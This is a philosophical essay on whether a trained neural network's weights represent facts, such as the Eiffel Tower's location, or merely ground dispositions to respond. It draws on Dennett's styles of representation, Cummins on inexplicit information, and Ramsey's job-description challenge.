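# Tacit representation and whether network weights encode knowledge or only dispositions

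## What is in a neural network's weights, and what is the dispute about?

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts these weights until the network does its task well, and people commonly say that a trained network holds its knowledge in its weights. They would say, for example, that a chatbot's weights contain the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But the file of weights is a very long list of numbers, and nothing in it looks like the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris."

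In philosophy, a tacit representation is content that people ascribe to a system because of what it was built or trained to do, although no distinct token inside the system carries it. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether this is a real kind of representation. Some hold that a neural network's weights stand for things in the world. Others hold that the weights stand for nothing and only make the network respond in certain ways, much as the structure of sugar makes it dissolve in water.

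### Weights and activations

The standard description comes from connectionism, the research program that tries to explain thinking with neural networks. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky 1988) describes each unit as having a number, called its activation, which it computes from the activations of its neighbors. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit's activation up, and a negative weight pushes it down. Activations enter at the input units, pass through hidden units, and come out at the output units. Most networks also give each unit a bias, a constant added to its weighted inputs. Training sets the biases too, so "the weights" usually includes them, and engineers call the weights and biases together the network's parameters.

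The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a very small network that computes the logical "and" as an illustration. It has two input units, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and one output unit. Suppose both weights are 1, the bias is −1.5, and the output unit switches on when the weighted inputs plus the bias total more than zero. If both inputs are 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the output is 1. If only one input is 1, the total is −0.5, and the output is 0. The network computes "and", but no part of it spells out a rule for "and". Nor are the two weights specific to "and", since they compute "or" when the bias is −0.5.

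Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, describes a simple learning procedure, the delta rule, which changes each weight by

Δw = ε × (t − a) × o

where t is the activation the receiving unit should have had, a is the activation it did have, o is the output of the sending unit, and ε is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. If the output unit should have been 1 and was 0, every connection from an active unit gets a little stronger. Backpropagation extends the idea to networks with hidden units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network that learns to sort photographs of faces into male and female. It starts with random weights, and after each photograph the procedure nudges all of them slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the right answer. After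 many rounds the network may also sort faces it has never met. At no point does anyone enter a statement about how the faces differ.

After training, a network's weights stay the same for every input and remain stored when the machine is off. The network computes new activations for each input, and they exist only while it processes that input. Rumelhart similarly holds that only very short-term storage can occur in the states of the units, and that long-term storage takes place in the connections.

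### One pass through a language model

Current language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts what comes next in a text. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) traces how one processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each with two parts.

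The attention layer comes first. It lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, so that the vector at "in" can pick up something from "Eiffel" and "Tower". (Engineers call the numbers that govern this mixing "attention weights". The model computes them afresh for each input, so in the terms used here they are activations.) The MLP layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, write the kind of MLP layer that modern models use as

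MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx))

The vector x is the layer's input. The matrices A and G each turn x into a longer list of numbers. The fixed function σ applies to each entry of the list from G, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the matrix B turns the result back into a vector of the same length as x. A, G and B are weights. The input x, the final output and every value computed in between are activations.

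After the last block, the model uses the vector at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. With this prompt, "Paris" gets the highest. To write longer text, the model adds a token to the prompt and runs again.

The word "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt, so whatever connects the tower with the city must come from the model's only other source, its weights. If the prompt instead began with a story in which engineers had moved the tower to Rome, the model could answer "Rome" by carrying information forward from the prompt in its activations.

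The dispute is about weights because activations are less controversial candidates for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* hypothesizes that a language model's activations refer to objects in the world and can be true or false, and distinguishes them from the more permanent weights, which "encode the model's learned knowledge". Rumelhart likewise says that the pattern of activation captures what a system is representing at a given time. Someone can accept these claims and still ask whether the weights represent anything. A model that is processing a recipe, or is switched off, has no activation that concerns the Eiffel Tower, but people still say it knows where the tower is. If anything in the model represents that fact at that moment, the weights do.

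### Representations, vehicles and contents

A street map of Toronto is a representation in the everyday sense. Its vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing, is paper and ink, and its content is the layout of the streets. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to computers, where the vehicle may be any physical or computational carrier. The map can be wrong, for instance if it shows a bridge that the city has pulled down. It is also useful as a map because of what it shows. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that someone who could only use the map to soak up spilled milk would not be using its information about Toronto.

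A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and has its effects partly because of what it stands for. Not everyone accepts every part of this definition. Yetman offers four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state is a causal part of the mechanism behind that behavior. These conditions do not include the possibility of error. A map with the right highways and the wrong side streets works well for a driver who stays on the highways, and Yetman concludes that accuracy alone does not explain success. Harding's earlier proposal, which Yetman discusses, does require that a representation could misrepresent.

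Harding's conditions concern patterns of activation, and conditions of this kind need some adjustment before they apply to weights. Yetman measures information as mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), which is the drop in uncertainty about the state R once the value of the feature z is known. A trained weight has the same value for every input, so there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, and the mutual information is zero. To say that a weight carries information about the Eiffel Tower, one has to compare networks that were trained differently. If the training text had put the tower in Lyon, the weights would have been different.

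### Dispositions and their causal bases

A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way if certain conditions arise. Sugar is soluble, for example, even if it never touches water. The condition is the stimulus (contact with water), and the response is the manifestation (dissolving). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that, according to many philosophers, something can block the manifestation while the disposition remains: a glass in thick packing material is still fragile, though it would not break if someone struck it. A language model has dispositions in the same sense. It is disposed to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", whether or not anyone ever types the prompt.

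The causal basis of a disposition is the physical structure that gives a thing that disposition. Sugar dissolves because of its molecules and the way they hold together. In *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that every disposition has such a basis. They imagine someone knocking an object in a world where earlier conditions fully determine what happens next. If the object is fragile, it is bound to break, so some condition must be enough to produce the breaking. The object's contribution to that condition is the basis of its fragility. The main objection comes from physics. An electron seems to have no parts, and some philosophers think its charge is a disposition without a causal basis.

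Both sides agree that the basis of the model's disposition to answer "Paris" is its weights, together with the network's wiring. They disagree about whether the weights also represent anything. Being the basis of a disposition does not settle this. Sugar's molecular structure is the basis of its disposition to dissolve in water, but nobody thinks the structure represents water. A map that guides a driver, by contrast, helps to ground the driver's disposition to turn left at the right corner, and it also represents the corner.

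The same disposition can also have different bases in different things. One object is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure and another because the bonds between its molecules are weak. Two language models with very different weights may both answer "Paris", so we can tell little from the answer alone about how either model produces it.

### From knowledge in the connections to stored facts

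Smolensky writes that the weights in a connectionist network are "usually regarded as encoding the system's knowledge". Rumelhart lists the claim that "all the knowledge is in the connections" among the assumptions that separate connectionist models from conventional ones. In a conventional program, one part of the machine can look up a stored statement and act on it. In a network, Rumelhart writes, knowledge is built into the processor itself and directly determines the course of processing. Rumelhart also writes that the pattern of connections "constitutes what the system knows and determines how it will respond". The first half of that phrase describes knowledge and the second describes a disposition, and Rumelhart moves from one to the other without comment. Much of the later argument is about whether that step is justified.

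Smolensky spoke of a system's knowledge as a whole, but engineers now make a more specific claim about separate facts, which one could in principle count. Garcia and colleagues open their paper by stating that large language models "store factual knowledge in their parameters", and they follow earlier work in placing this knowledge in the MLP layers, as pairs of keys and values.

Their definition of storage is exact. Take a set of vectors that serve as questions (k₁, k₂ and so on) and a set that serve as possible answers. A layer g stores the facts that pair them up if, for every question kᵢ with right answer v and every wrong answer v′,

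⟨g(kᵢ), v⟩ > ⟨g(kᵢ), v′⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which here scores how well the layer's output matches an answer. The definition requires the right answer always to score highest. Because this condition concerns only inputs and outputs, a philosopher who thinks that weights merely ground dispositions could accept it as it stands, since a layer that meets it has the right dispositions. The definition can leave open whether the weights that produce the scores also represent the facts.

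Looser uses of "representation" would settle the dispute by definition. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, describes the tacit notion as resting on a close link between a system's dispositions and what it supposedly represents "inexplicitly". In *Demands on a representational theory*, another chapter of the same book, Ramsey complains that many researchers will describe any architecture that causes a system's performance as encoding its knowledge. On that usage, a network's weights represent simply because they cause its performance. Every other mechanism also counts as a representation of something, so a purely mechanical account of the mind becomes almost impossible to state.

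### The possible answers

With a stricter sense in place, there are four main positions.

One possibility is that the weights represent each fact. Something in them has the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and something else has the content that Rome is in Italy. Budding notes that individual weights generally do not match up with individual rules, so each fact would have to be represented by a pattern across many weights, and the patterns for different facts may overlap.

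Alternatively, the weights may represent things only as a whole. The full set would then represent a body of facts, or some region of the world, but no part or pattern within it would specifically represent the location of the Eiffel Tower. Smolensky's phrase about "the system's knowledge" fits this reading at least as well as the first.

Ramsey argues that the weights represent nothing. In his view, they play an important causal role by grounding the network's dispositions, but calling them representations adds no explanation. Dennett and Cummins had earlier distinguished several ways in which a system can have information without representing it explicitly. Ramsey argues that cognitive science should give up the notion of tacit representation altogether.

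Finally, the contrast between knowledge and dispositions may be false. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* describes the view that believing something just is having a suitable set of dispositions. These may be dispositions to behave in certain ways or to enter other mental states, and on some versions they include dispositions to have conscious experiences. If this view is right, showing that a network has only dispositions would not show that it lacks beliefs. The view is compatible with Ramsey's, which is about representation rather than belief, so someone could hold both that a language model's weights represent nothing and that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

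## How can a system have information that it nowhere states?

The idea that a machine can hold knowledge without storing it explicitly does not depend on neural networks. In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett developed it using a pocket calculator, which shows 4 when someone types 2 + 2. He asked whether the calculator represents the truths of arithmetic, and distinguished three ways it might do so: explicitly, implicitly or tacitly.

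### Dennett's three styles of representation

On Dennett's definition, information is explicit only if the system contains a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in a place where the system can use it. The object must come from a set of elements that have an interpretation, as words do. The definition, which Chandler quotes in *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), also requires a mechanism "for reading or parsing the formula". A calculator with "2 + 2 = 4" scratched on the inside of its case would not explicitly represent the sum, because no part of it could read the scratches.

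A system's implicit information is whatever follows logically from its explicit information. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". It implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never drawn that conclusion. Chandler doubts that such information explains anything unless the system can actually derive it. Dennett imagined four people whose different beliefs all imply that there has been a murder in Trafalgar Square, and who all give the same answer when asked about it. Chandler replies that they give the same answer simply because each of them can work it out.

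The calculator fits neither description. Suppose it adds in binary, as digital circuits generally do. To add two one-digit numbers, part of its circuitry must output a 1 (the digit to carry) exactly when both inputs are 1. This is the "and" function, which a network with two weights and a bias can also compute. The circuit contains no statement that 1 + 1 = 10 from which anything could follow. Dennett says the calculator has a "dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions" and represents arithmetic tacitly. Spitzer contrasts it with a calculator that finds each answer in a table, whose entries would be explicit representations because the machine looks them up and uses them.

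Dennett admitted that "tacit" had so far received "only an impressionistic, ostensive definition". Spitzer defines a tacit representation more generally as the thing that gives a system some disposition. On this definition, a tacit representation is the causal basis of the disposition and also has content.

Dennett also allowed for tacit representation that comes and goes. An automatic elevator may run one program on workdays and another at night and on weekends. Neither program has to include a statement about what day it is. While the weekend program runs, the elevator has know-how suited to a weekend, which Dennett called "transient tacit" representation. He thought explicit representations may replace such switching as machines have to cope with more situations.

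Even a system that stores explicit rules must first have the tacit know-how to use them. Dennett takes this argument from Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who distinguished knowing how from knowing that. Suppose a machine adds by consulting a written rule for addition. It must be able to read the rule, find the numbers it applies to and carry out each step. If it does this by consulting more written rules, it must be able to use those too, and so on without end. At some point the machine must do the right thing without consulting anything.

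Dennett's opponents Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who hold that thinking consists of operations on explicit symbols, also accept that hardwired processes apply some of the rules, as Steiner notes in *Mental Explicitness* (2005). So every system that uses explicit rules needs some mechanism that works without them. Ryle's argument would hold whether or not that mechanism represents anything.

### Representation without representations

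In a 1988 commentary on Dennett's book in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, M. P. Smith finds the account of tacit knowledge ambiguous. Smith points out that "represent" has a sense that does not require any representations, as when a citizen has representation in Washington. The circuits that do a computer's arithmetic may "represent" the laws of arithmetic in a similarly thin sense, because engineers designed them to conform to those laws. But Smith argues that a working circuit no more contains representations of those laws than a paper airplane in flight contains representations of the laws of aerodynamics. Smith thinks the elevator example commits Dennett to this reading.

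Spitzer uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation to argue that tacit representations are real representations. On this account, a state represents something only if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because smoke does not have that function. Spitzer thinks the calculator's circuitry meets both conditions, because it contains information about how to do arithmetic, in the everyday sense of "information", and its designers gave it the function of carrying that information.

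The paper airplane is still a problem. The circuit's obvious function is to add. If that alone gives it the function of carrying information about how to add, then the airplane's folds, which have the function of making it fly, carry information about how to fly. Spitzer might accept this, having argued that features of a female cricket's body tacitly represent how to find a mate. But then any structure suited to its function would tacitly represent something, and calling a network's weights tacit representations would tell us little about them.

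### A chess program and its queen

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) starts from another of Dennett's examples. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

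Cummins asks which representations a system has while it runs, whatever its program contains. A chess program might include a rule for forming, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece available. If those circumstances often arise early in the game, the running system will often form the goal of deploying its queen, although this goal appears nowhere in the program. Cummins calls that case boring and assumes that the system never represents such a goal. He is interested in the possibility that the system has the information anyway, and that the information helps explain how it plays. He calls this inexplicit information and allows that it may be false.

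A system can have information because of the order in which its program does things. For example, a system that diagnoses faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if its memory contains no token with that content, because it could not have reached the instruction otherwise. Cummins calls such information control-implicit and says that almost every computer program has some.

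A chess program could come to favor its queen in the same way. Suppose it considers moves by low-rated pieces first, and turns to a higher-rated piece only if it has found no acceptable move. A designer might choose this order to keep the queen at home. But suppose also that the routine that scores moves gives a lot of credit for aggression, because its designer was thinking of later stages of the game. Few early moves by the lesser pieces will score well, so the program will turn to the queen too soon, as if only a queen move would do.

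Other information is domain-implicit, which means that it depends partly on the system's surroundings. Cummins imagines directions to a house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." They do not state where the house is, and nobody could deduce its location from them, even knowing the starting point. A visitor with one set of directions to Cummins's house and another to Paul's could not tell whether the two live in the same place without following both sets, in the street or on a detailed map. The directions still carry information about where the house is, because they would be wrong if they led somewhere else.

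Similarly, the queen might come out early because the program has poor tactics for controlling the center, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins remarks that early deployment is then the opponent's goal, although it is still a flaw in the program. Chandler would rather say that the program tacitly desires to have its queen out, because its behavior has the function of bringing this about. But that account fits badly with a side effect that nobody intended.

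### Executing a rule and knowing it

The remaining case comes closest to a network's weights. A system may execute a rule without representing it. Cummins illustrates this with FIXIT, an imaginary program that diagnoses faulty appliances and contains the rule

IF APPLIANCE DOESN'T START THEN FIND OUT IF IT IS PLUGGED IN

Most people believe that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and they work out from this that they should check the plug. An expert checks the plug without working this out first.

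AI researchers once argued about whether to give programs their knowledge as procedures or as declarative statements. They concluded that the choice depended on convenience for the task, and in 1976 Drew McDermott told them never to discuss it again. Cummins reopens the question because the usual view, that these are two formats for the same knowledge, seems wrong. A system with the procedural rule in memory knows what to do, but one with only the corresponding declarative belief must work it out, so it needs some ability to reason from ends to means. It will also be slower and make different errors.

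FIXIT might also have the rule merely as an instruction in its program, which it carries out but cannot consult. Cummins gives the example of a chess program with an instruction to deploy the queen early in the game. As it runs, the program represents the positions of the pieces and the fact that the game has just begun. It does not represent the instruction, except in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents "if pulled, then stretch". Executing the instruction amounts to having a disposition to bring the queen out early.

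Cummins concludes that the program does not believe or know that it should bring the queen out early. Beliefs can serve as premises in reasoning, and evidence can count for or against them. A player who believed in early queen moves could infer that a certain pawn should move out of the way, and might drop the belief after repeatedly losing the queen. The program cannot reason from its instruction or revise it in light of evidence. Cummins is willing to treat the program's representation of the current position as something like a belief, because the program can use it as something like a premise.

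A common reply is that the program has procedural knowledge, meaning that it knows how to deploy the queen. Cummins answers that rubber bands do not know how to stretch, and that we ordinarily attribute know-how only to systems we already consider cognitive. In a commentary, Smith accepts that rules can be procedural representations, but only where they appear as more or less separable components at some level of the system, and criticizes Dennett for leaving this category out.

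Skills that people learn make the rubber band look like too easy an example. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* considers a cyclist, who stays upright by apparently conforming to the rule

curvature of the path ∝ angle of unbalance / speed²

At half the speed, a cyclist leaning at the same angle must take a curve four times as tight. The cyclist might conform to this rule as a falling stone conforms to the laws of motion, without representing it, or might follow it as a cook follows a recipe without being aware of it. By Cummins's standards, most cyclists do not know the rule, since they could not use it as a premise or weigh evidence for it. But unlike the stone, they conform because they learned to, by practicing and falling off. Cummins's standards separate beliefs from everything else, so they group learned skills with the elasticity of rubber. A trained network's abilities are more like the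 cyclist's skill than like a rubber band's elasticity.

### What reads a network's weights?

A chess computer's program is stored in a file on its disk, but Cummins argues that this doesn't mean the chess player represents its own instructions. The file represents them to a different system, the interpreter, which is the software that reads the file as data and carries out the instructions. The chess player has no access to the file. Engineers could also build the same chess player directly as a circuit, and then nothing would read its program.

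A language model's weights are in a file too, and software loads them and multiplies vectors by them. It would do the same with the weights of a network that predicts the weather, so what it does with a weight doesn't depend on whether the weight has anything to do with Paris. If engineers built the weights into a chip as fixed electrical resistances, no software would need to read them, and the model would still complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

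It is hard to find anything inside the network that reads the weights. Smolensky describes a network's behavior as coming about "not by interpreting hard rules but by satisfying soft constraints". Each layer passes on only its activations, so if later layers read anything, they read those.

The engineers' description of MLP layers as keys and values suggests a different answer. If an input vector selects one stored value over the others and later layers use that value, the process starts to look like Spitzer's calculator with the table. Which description is right depends on whether the layer really holds separate items for an input to select, not on the name "key-value memory".

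People who inspect a network's weights are outside the system, like the chess programmer. Cummins says that a rule in a program shows what its programmer believed, and Spitzer notes that the rules of arithmetic guided the design of the calculator. A language model has no such programmer or designer. The writers of the training text knew where the tower is, but the engineers who ran the training may never have thought about it.

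### How a trained network fares

By Dennett's definition, the weights represent nothing explicitly unless some mechanism reads them. Chandler observes that writers on the subject generally want to exclude connection weights from explicit representation, because the system cannot evaluate the information in them or use it in further reasoning. The weights cannot represent things implicitly either, because implicit information must follow from explicit sentences. That leaves tacit representation. The network resembles the calculator here, since both have a structure that produces right answers without seeming to consult a statement of them. The weights would be the permanent kind of tacit representation. The elevator's transient kind would have to depend on activations, for example when an instruction at the start of a prompt changes how the model responds to the rest.

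It is less clear what the weights would tacitly represent. Spitzer limits tacit representation to know-how, and says that systems represent knowledge of facts explicitly or implicitly. On that view, the weights could tacitly represent how to continue a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, but not the fact that the tower is in Paris.

Chandler instead uses a network's function to determine what it tacitly believes. Smolensky describes a network that learns to follow Ohm's law, by which voltage equals current times resistance. A network trained on a limited set of examples may only approximate such a law. Chandler says that the network tacitly believes the law, and not the slightly different relation it computes, because its function is to give answers that agree with the law. This reasoning is awkward for language models if their function is to predict text. A model's success in training depends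 on how texts describe the Eiffel Tower, whether or not they are right, so its tacit content might be that texts place the tower in Paris, rather than that the tower is there.

Cummins's kinds of inexplicit information apply unevenly to transformers. A standard transformer runs the same blocks in the same order for every input, so the fact that processing has reached the twentieth block carries no information about the input. Some models send different tokens through different sub-networks, and a token's route could carry such information. Domain-implicit information is easier to find. The network identifies each token only by a number, and a separate vocabulary table links each number to a piece of text. With a different table, the same weights would produce nonsense. Like the directions to the house, the weights depend on something outside themselves to give the right result.

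The most important comparison is with executed rules. A switched-off model has the disposition to answer "Paris", but nothing in it is serving as a premise. If someone then asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in, and the model forms an activation that stands for Paris before answering "France", that activation would serve as something like a premise. Cummins called this kind of case boring. In his example, a chess program that never mentions the queen builds a representation of the goal as it runs. This may be the usual case for language models. The running model would represent where the tower is, and its weights would cause it to form that representation.

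It is harder to say whether a network assesses evidence. During training, its weights change in response to errors, which looks like a form of sensitivity to evidence. But a separate procedure makes those changes, and it no longer runs in an ordinary deployed model. Whether the network ever assesses evidence about the tower therefore depends on whether the training procedure counts as part of the network. In a brain, the processes that change the connections clearly belong to the same system.

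Some philosophers set a standard that the weights can meet more easily. Steiner describes a "procedural" view, held by Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, on which a content is explicit if the system can easily access it and use it in many ways. A model that can use the tower's location to answer a question, correct a caption and plan a trip does fairly well by this standard, however its weights are arranged. Steiner objects that the view confuses information a system could access with information it is accessing now, and so loses the distinction between a standing disposition and an occurring state. Steiner's own definition requires a distinct structure with the function of carrying that one content. The structure may share parts with others, but weights that store several contents in exactly the same place do not qualify. Smith similarly requires separable components, so on both accounts whether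 a language model qualifies depends on how its weights divide up.

Cummins denies that executed rules are knowledge or belief, "even tacit knowledge or belief", but gives them an "essential" place in explanation. His reasons are that only the instructions a system executes allow its knowledge to produce behavior, and that without them it would have no representations. The parallel claim about weights is plausible, since a network's activations could not represent anything if its weights did not shape them. But one can explain, number by number, how the weights shape the activations without mentioning Paris, and Cummins does not say what that explanation would lose by leaving Paris out.

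## Does tacit representation amount to no more than a disposition?

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey turns the question that Cummins left open into a general test. For each kind of state that cognitive scientists call a representation, he asks what we would fail to explain if we called it something else.

Ramsey suspects that habit often keeps the word "representation" in use. *Demands on a representational theory*, the book's first chapter, compares representations to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, a solid sphere explained how the stars kept their relative positions as they circled the Earth each day. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so the stars could stand still without a sphere, but he and others kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey thinks that internal representations explain something in theories that treat thinking as manipulating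 symbols, but that researchers then carried them over into theories of neural networks, where they mostly explain nothing.

### The job-description challenge

Ramsey's job description challenge is to say what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation, much as biologists looking for genes in the chemistry of cells needed some idea of what a gene does. An answer has to explain, in mechanical or computational terms, how the state's content is relevant to what the state does. It cannot rely on a little person inside the machine who understands the state, because that would leave the understanding unexplained. It also cannot be so loose that almost anything counts as a representation.

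Suppose a biologist says that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, replies that it only absorbs a certain chemical. Ramsey points out that the biologist has posited a sponge. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) stresses that describing it as a "pump" would be false as well as useless.

To decide whether something is a representation, Ramsey asks whether describing it as one brings some explanatory benefit, and admits that answering this takes judgment. It isn't enough that we can describe a system as if it represented things, because we can do that with any system. We could even say that a rock stays put because it believes it should keep still. Nor can we require that there be no other way to describe the system, because physics could in principle describe even a person reading a map, atom by atom.

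The challenge is also separate from the question of where content comes from. A compass needle has its content because its position depends on magnetic north, but it works as a representation because people use it to find their way. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing about that use. Similarly, a model's training history may explain why its weights would be about Paris rather than Lyon, if they are about anything, but it doesn't show that they work as representations.

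Ramsey thinks that two notions of representation meet the challenge. Grush (2008) explains both in a review that shares the book's title, *Representation Reconsidered*. Input-output representations are the signals that pass between the parts of a system that splits a task into smaller tasks. If a machine multiplies by adding repeatedly, one of its parts must add, and we can see that part as an adder only if we take its input and output signals to stand for numbers. Tonneau notes that Ramsey later has doubts about this kind. Simulation representations are the elements of an internal model that a system uses to work things out about something else, much as a traveler uses a map to plan a route.

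Ramsey argues that the receptor and tacit notions of representation both fail, and his case against tacit representation builds on his case against receptors.

### From receptors to weights

A receptor is a state that responds reliably to something. Neuroscientists commonly say that a cell in the visual cortex represents edges because edges make it fire. But the firing pin in a gun responds reliably to the trigger, and gunmakers put it there for that reason. Sprevak (2011), in another review titled *Representation Reconsidered*, adds the spark plug, which mediates between a car's accelerator and its drive shaft. Neither part represents anything. Ramsey concludes that a receptor is a causal relay, and that calling it one explains just as much as calling it a representation.

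Tacit representation turns the receptor around. As Grush puts the parallel, people see a receptor as a representation because certain things reliably cause it, and they see a tacit state as a representation because it reliably causes certain things. Ramsey's argument against the tacit notion then has four premises:

1. People call a network's weights representations because the weights ground the network's abilities.
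2. Grounding an ability or disposition is what every causal basis does.
3. If that were enough to make something a representation, representations would be nearly everywhere.
4. We lose no explanation if we say only that the weights ground dispositions.

If all four are true, researchers have no good reason to call the weights representations. Tonneau collects Ramsey's examples of what would otherwise follow, which include rocks that know how to roll down hills, copy machines that know how to collate papers, and vases that represent the fact that they break if hit hard enough.

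*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward 2026) contains the most recent version of this reasoning. Philosophers have mostly discussed states that describe the world, but Ward examines directive states, which shape what a system does. Some of these are clearly representations, such as a blueprint that shows a builder where to put a wall. Others, which Ward calls triggers, reliably cause a specific behavior and do nothing more. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but they are not a command to distribute it. Similarly, the firing of a motor neuron in the spine tends to make a muscle contract without representing the instruction "contract".

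If motor neurons don't represent what they bring about, weights seem even less likely to do so, because a neuron fires on particular occasions while a trained weight is the same on every occasion. A weight is therefore more like the nerve's connection to the muscle than like a signal in the nerve.

### Rocks, vases and copy machines

Researchers do infer stored knowledge from abilities. Garcia and colleagues define the storage of facts entirely by which answers an MLP layer scores highest. But someone might also think that weights represent because training made them depend on facts about the world, or because their structure resembles the structure of what they are about. An argument against tacit representation leaves those reasons unanswered.

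Every causal basis grounds a disposition by definition, but only some ground abilities, and a defender of tacit representation could try to use that difference. An ability is something that can be done well or badly. Limiting tacit representation to structures that ground abilities would therefore exclude a vase's disposition to break, but not a copy machine's ability to collate. The defender might next require that the system learned its ability. This excludes the copy machine but not the immune system, which after one bout of measles is disposed to fight the virus off quickly. Ramsey uses the immune system as an example of something that responds reliably to infections without representing them, so anyone who thinks that learning makes the difference has to explain why it doesn't make the immune system represent infections.

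In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert proposes a restriction that would also rule out the immune system. A state is a mental representation only if it belongs to an architecture that explains intelligent behavior, helps guide behavior toward the things it is supposedly about, and acquired this role through distinctively cognitive processes (Rupert's example is backpropagation). Rupert takes no position on whether anything outside such systems represents, so on this account it wouldn't matter much if vases did in some thin sense.

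A language model's weights fit the first and third parts well, because backpropagation set them and they belong to a system that people build to behave intelligently. The second part is harder to meet because it requires some particular group of weights to contribute specifically to the model's behavior regarding the Eiffel Tower, and whether any group does so depends on how the model works. Rupert is also mainly defending states that vary with what they represent, as activations do but fixed weights don't.

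*Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion by adding a different restriction, that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This explains why nobody asks what a firing pin represents. If the restriction also held for tacit representation, whether weights represent would depend on whether people see language models as organisms, and it seems that it shouldn't depend on that.

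Even if no restriction works and the ubiquity objection succeeds, it shows only that grounding an ability is not enough to make something a representation. Some things that ground abilities are also representations, such as a driver's map.

### Symbols in a computer's memory

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, objects that Ramsey's argument proves too much. Morgan presents the objection as a rough sketch in part of a footnote, but it may be the most serious one the argument faces.

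Morgan traces the argument to a faulty picture of explicit representation, which the cognitive scientist David Kirsh called the "bewitching image of a word printed on a page". A symbol in a computer need not resemble a printed word. The machine may scatter a symbol's parts across memory, and they count as that symbol only because of how the processor reads them. For example, one program may treat the binary digits 01010000 as the letter P and another as the number 80, and nothing in the digits favors either reading. Which symbol they are depends on what they dispose the machine to do. So if weights are not representations because they merely ground dispositions, the symbols in a conventional program aren't representations either, yet Ramsey thinks some of those symbols are genuine representations.

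Ramsey could answer by pointing to what a computer can do with a stored symbol. Even if the symbol's parts are scattered, the computer keeps a record of where they are, so it can fetch, copy, compare or overwrite that symbol while leaving everything else in memory alone. Several programs can also use the same stored symbol for different purposes, as when the letter P is used in a search, a spelling check and a printout. The symbol therefore has a role as a distinct item, beyond grounding some disposition or other.

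It is not entirely clear how weights compare with stored symbols. The same weights are reused across many different tasks, but they are less easily accessed separately. An ordinary MLP layer multiplies its input by all of its weights every time, and no step retrieves only the weights relevant to the Eiffel Tower. However, the input determines which of the layer's hidden units become strongly active, and this could be a kind of selection. If so, stored symbols and weights may differ only in degree.

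Ramsey can also answer more directly that the job-description challenge doesn't make explicitness the reason a symbol represents. According to Grush, Ramsey's second chapter rejects the standard account of why symbols in classical theories are representations, arguing that their roles in the machine don't explain why their supposed content matters. Symbols meet the challenge only where they serve as the inputs and outputs of subtasks or as elements of a model. Ramsey can therefore agree with Morgan that a symbol that only grounded dispositions would not be a representation.

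If this answer is right, and being explicit is not what makes a symbol represent, then lacking a distinct token does not stop weights from representing. Whether they represent depends on what they do.

### What would an explanation lose?

The argument depends most on its last premise, that we lose nothing by speaking of dispositions. A disposition by itself explains very little. If someone asks why a model answered "Paris", saying that it was disposed to do so does little more than rule out a fluke. A fuller explanation would describe how the weights turn the prompt into a vector that favors "Paris". Ramsey's replacement for talk of representation is therefore incomplete until someone describes the disposition's causal basis, and that description might need to appeal to representational content after all.

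An explanation in terms of single numbers doesn't mention content, but this proves little, because by Ramsey's own account a low-level description can always leave out representations, even genuine ones. It is more useful to consider the kind of explanation people would actually give. They might say that the model forms a vector that stands for the Eiffel Tower, and that certain weights in an MLP layer transform it into a vector that raises the probability of "Paris". In this explanation, the activations have content, while the weights lead from one activation to the next. The weights need not represent the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, just as a railway line that takes trains from Lyon to Paris doesn't represent the fact that the two cities are connected.

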